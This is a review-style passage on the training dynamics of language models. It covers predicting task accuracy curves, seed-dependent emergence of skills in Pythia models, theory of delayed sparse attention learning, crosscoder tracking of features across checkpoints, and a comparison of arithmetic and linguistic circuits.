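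K(i, j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²)

This similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with σ setting how fast. A method called kernel ridge regression turns the similarities into a weight β_j for each of the other tasks. The prediction for task c at step t is then

predicted accuracy(c, t) = Σ β_j × accuracy(j, t)

The weights are the same at every step, so the predicted curve is a fixed mixture of the other tasks' curves.

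For 26 held-out composites, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. The predictions were off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. In OLMo 2 7B, the prediction for translating French into English capitals was almost perfect (R² of 0.99), but the one for English into French capitals was much worse (0.51).

R² here is the squared correlation, so it can be high even if a curve has the right shape but the wrong level. When the researchers mixed only the curves of simple tasks, R² fell in seven of the nine models and rose in two, but the average error grew in all nine, by 13.5 points on average. The curves of simple tasks apparently contain a good deal of information about when a composite task improves, but much less about how accurate the model becomes.

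The method estimates a missing accuracy curve from the other tasks' accuracies at the same training step, so it does not forecast future accuracy. It also needs a model that already answers some of the held-out task's prompts correctly. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so the plain average of the other curves might correlate well with the missing one. Comparing the method with that average would show how much the function vectors add.

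### Ten seeds, widely different dates

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. They tested four skills: repeating a string of digits, completing a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and identifying the indirect object. A skill emerges when the correct next token becomes the model's most likely prediction.

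The same skill emerged at widely different training steps in different seeds, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. All ten seeds of the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned to repeat the string, but some smaller models still had not by the end of training.

Baherwani and colleagues report that most models of about GPT-2 small's size never learned to identify the indirect object. That result depends on a strict test, in which the correct name must score higher than every other token. *Copying Before Suppression* compared only the two names and found that Pythia 160M strongly favored the correct one by the end of training.

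Each date also comes from a single prompt, which probably exaggerates the randomness. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same task could emerge at different steps within one run, depending on the prompt. They suspect that a model learns when to apply a procedure separately from the procedure itself. Yao and colleagues averaged over many sentence pairs, and all ten Pythia 410M seeds had learned agreement by step 2,000. Agreement may simply be a more predictable skill, but averaging over many prompts would also make its date look steadier.

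In the examples that Baherwani and colleagues plot, the probability of the correct token stays very low and then jumps between neighbouring checkpoints. They present this as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that sudden emergence is an illusion created by pass-or-fail measures. It is only a partial answer, because probability can seem to jump even when the log-odds rise at a constant rate. For example, if the odds of the correct token rise tenfold every 1,000 steps, its probability goes from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%.

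### Forcing the model to look in the right place

To find out what changes at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues recorded each head's attention pattern at the first checkpoint that passed the test. They then replaced the attention patterns of heads in the preceding checkpoint with the recorded ones and left the rest of the model unchanged.

They ranked the heads by how much changing each one raised the probability of the correct token, then changed the top 16 together. This recovered most of the increase in probability. In the digit task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another attended to the token to be copied, and the model needed both.

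The preceding checkpoint could therefore use the information once the heads had located it. This resembles the naming task, where transplanting one head was enough to make an early model rank the right name higher. However, the copied pattern comes from the same prompt, so it contains the location of the answer. The researchers also chose the heads using the same effect they then reported. Testing these heads on new prompts would show whether the model lacked a general procedure or only the answer to one question.

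### Why sparse attention patterns take so long to learn

An attention pattern is sparse if a head takes nearly all its information from one or a few tokens. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain with a toy model why such patterns often appear after a long wait. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d numbers each, and the right answer depends only on the last one:

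y* = W* x_T

The model has to learn both the transformation W* and where to look. Its own answer is

y = W × Σ α_t x_t

where α_t is the share of attention that token t receives. At the start, every share is 1/T. With 512 tokens, the relevant one makes up 0.2% of what the model sees, so W receives a very weak signal. Attention has an even worse start. Because W begins at zero, looking at the right token does not improve the answer at all.

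Let w measure how far W has moved towards W*, and let Δ be the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the others. Early in training,

dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δ) / (T√d)

dΔ/dt ≈ w / (T√d)

At first only w grows. Once w is above zero, attention begins to shift to the right token. This shift strengthens the signal for w, and as w grows, attention shifts faster. The loss therefore barely changes for a long time and then drops quickly. Nam and colleagues' parity model has a similar delay for the same reason.

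Apart from a logarithmic factor, the wait is proportional to T√d, so doubling the sequence length T or quadrupling d doubles the wait. Simulations of the toy model agree closely, with fitted exponents of 0.99 for T and 0.49 for d. In ordinary two-layer transformers the exponents were quite different (0.80 and 1.29), so the theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size.

### Repetition shortens the wait

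If the relevant token appears B times in the same sequence, it starts with B times as much attention, and the toy model's wait becomes about B times shorter. Repetition across training examples helps for another reason. Suppose that one particular vector appears at the relevant position with probability p. The model soon learns how to transform that vector, and this is enough to start moving attention to the right position. The wait is then proportional to

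T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, a vector that appears in half of the examples cuts the wait by about 75%, but one that appears in a tenth of them cuts it by only about 17%.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on a recall task that needs an induction head. The model receives a list of key-value pairs and must give the value for one of the keys. Doubling the number of pairs made the skill emerge almost five times later, perhaps because the model has to learn two sparse patterns jointly. Repetition within a prompt made it emerge up to about four times sooner, and repetition across prompts up to about twice as soon. But too much repetition led the model to choose the most frequent value, a shortcut that works when the key occurs several times but fails on prompts without repeats.

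Frequency therefore affects timing in more than one way. The model gets more training on token pairs that occur often, and pairs that recur within a passage are also easier for the attention heads to learn.

### Random order among equally hard patterns

The theory predicts how long the wait should be but doesn't explain why seeds differ, since every run of the toy model starts from the same values. In Baherwani and colleagues' own toy task, a one-layer transformer receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. The network learned the 16 rules one at a time, with a sudden drop in loss for each, and different seeds learned them in different orders. The rules are equally common and similar in difficulty, so the starting weights seem to determine which one the network learns first.

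When the researchers pushed the heads' attention towards the correct bits, the network learned the whole task almost at once, so finding those bits was evidently the main obstacle. In another artificial task, a network with long inputs made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with a similar push it began to learn after about 100 steps.

Extra heads also helped. The researchers suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one early. This could explain why larger Pythia models acquire skills sooner and more reliably. But those models also have more layers and wider MLP blocks, and adding layers made the parity task harder, so the artificial tasks don't establish whether the extra heads are responsible. Zucchet and colleagues also point out that networks without attention can learn abruptly.

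### A stable average order with random dates

The two sets of results look contradictory, but they describe different things. These invented dates are for two skills in five seeds of one model:

| Seed | Repeats a string (step) | Continues a list (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 25,000 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Average | 11,200 | 35,000 |

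The point in training when a model learns to repeat a string varies about sixfold across seeds, so knowing it for one seed isn't enough to predict it well for another. Repetition still comes first on average and in four of the five seeds, with the order reversed only in seed 3. A seed that is slow at everything learns each skill later but in the same order.

A rough calculation shows how much randomness a correlation of 0.81 allows. Suppose that the logarithm of each date is the skill's own average plus a random deviation for that run. The correlation between two runs is then

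correlation = V_skill / (V_skill + V_run)

where V_skill is the variance between skills and V_run is the variance of the deviations. At 0.81, V_run is about 23% of V_skill. If skills typically differ from the middle of the list by a factor of four, individual runs can typically differ from a skill's average by a factor of about two. This is only a guide, because the 0.81 comes from different models and includes many ties.

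The order of two skills should therefore be stable when they differ greatly in frequency or difficulty, or when one depends on the other, and close to random when they are alike in these respects. The published results are consistent with this but hardly test it. The studies share only one model size, 410 million weights, and the randomness is greatest in smaller models. Running the 91 tasks on all ten seeds of Pythia 410M would show directly which parts of the order depend on the seed.

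### Tracking features with crosscoders

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracks a model's internal features during training, whereas accuracy curves show only what the model can do. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If they train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, each one learns its own dictionary, and matching entries across dictionaries is difficult.

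A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together:

f(x) = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b)

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b′_c

Here a_c(x) holds the activations of checkpoint c on token x, and f(x) lists how active each feature is. The matrices E_c map the activations to features, and σ sets most features to zero. All checkpoints share f(x), but each has its own matrix D_c for turning f(x) back into activations. If a feature does not exist at some checkpoint, training shrinks its column in that D_c almost to zero, so the column's length measures how strong the feature is at that checkpoint.

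Ge and colleagues studied one middle layer each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form at about step 1,000, after the models had learned much of the unigram and bigram statistics. Once formed, most lasted for a large part of the remaining checkpoints, although their directions kept rotating slowly.

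In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for repeated sequences arose later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the idea that induction needs previous-token information. But the attention heads that Tigges and colleagues studied were already performing induction soon after step 1,000 in most Pythia models, so the later features cannot mark the skill's first appearance. They might represent induction on particular kinds of text, or the search might have missed earlier versions because they were not distinct enough.

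More complex features tended to peak later, but the relation was weak. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 features for complexity, and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31. Complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The timing of individual features is much less orderly than that of average accuracies on whole tasks.

Ge and colleagues also studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia 160M, using sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb. Three of these later features each made the largest contribution at different times. At every stage, a few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore most of the behaviour. As with the attention heads for agreement in Pythia 1B, the model kept the skill while the components that contributed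 most to it changed.

### What subnetworks add to behavioural curves

As in sparse parity, the average loss shows almost none of this. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites a 2025 finding by Kangaslahti and colleagues that breakthroughs occur often during training but disappear in the average. Testing many tasks separately reveals them, but gives only a list of when each skill appeared.

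Two skills can emerge at the same checkpoint because they use the same new component or because two unrelated components formed at similar times. The accuracy curves would look the same in both cases, but ablating one skill's components and measuring the other skill would distinguish them. Interventions can also show what a failing model lacks, as the experiment with borrowed attention patterns did.

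This evidence is missing for the composite tasks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* suggests that a model passes a fixed threshold when a circuit for the task has formed, but it does not look for the circuits. One could search for the components that turn letters into capitals and ablate them at the checkpoint where the model first turns "run" into "RUNNING". If the model then answers "running", the composite skill uses the simple one. If it still answers "RUNNING", the order in which the two skills appeared is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

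### Do different skills have separate subnetworks?

Skills can help one another only if they share something. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five fully trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The tasks included short sums, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". To separate the skill from the form of the input, they wrote the same sums in digits and in words and also asked the models to spell out a sum without solving it.

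They found each circuit with EAP-IG and kept the 2.5% of connections with the highest scores. They then measured every circuit's faithfulness on every task. As in Tigges and colleagues' study, connections outside the circuit carry activations from a corrupted prompt, such as a different sum. A score of 0 means that the model behaves as if it had been given the corrupted prompt. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

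| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out sums | Agreement | "He" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out sums | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words are almost interchangeable, and neither helps with grammatical agreement. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits. They found broadly the same pattern in the other models and with larger circuits.

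The separation is less clean in the other direction. On sums in digits, the agreement circuit scores 0.24, which is 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score. In Qwen3-8B, the five circuits for tasks that involve neither calculation nor spelling out sums all score between 0.20 and 0.29 on this task. They may all contain a few connections that many tasks need, or a score in this range may be easy to get. Testing random circuits of the same size would help decide between these explanations.

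The grammar tasks do not share a single circuit either. The agreement circuit preserves about half of the preference for the right pronoun, but the pronoun circuit preserves only 22% of the preference for the right verb. The spelling-out circuit scores 0.48 on sums, compared with 0.60 for the arithmetic circuit. Kisako and colleagues found less transfer between tasks when they used the smallest circuit that passed a fixed score for each task, so some of the transfer probably came from surplus connections.

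They also warn that two circuits that share few connections are not necessarily independent, because those few may be important. Conversely, two tasks can share a connection to an MLP block and still use different neurons within it.

If these results also hold during training, learning grammatical agreement should do little to speed up arithmetic, and which appears first would depend mostly on how common and difficult each is. Addition in digits and addition in words should emerge closer together, though not necessarily at the same checkpoint, since the model also has to learn to read and write number words. Finished models cannot show whether the circuits were separate from the beginning, but the same comparison on OLMo checkpoints could show whether grammar and arithmetic start out with shared components and divide later.
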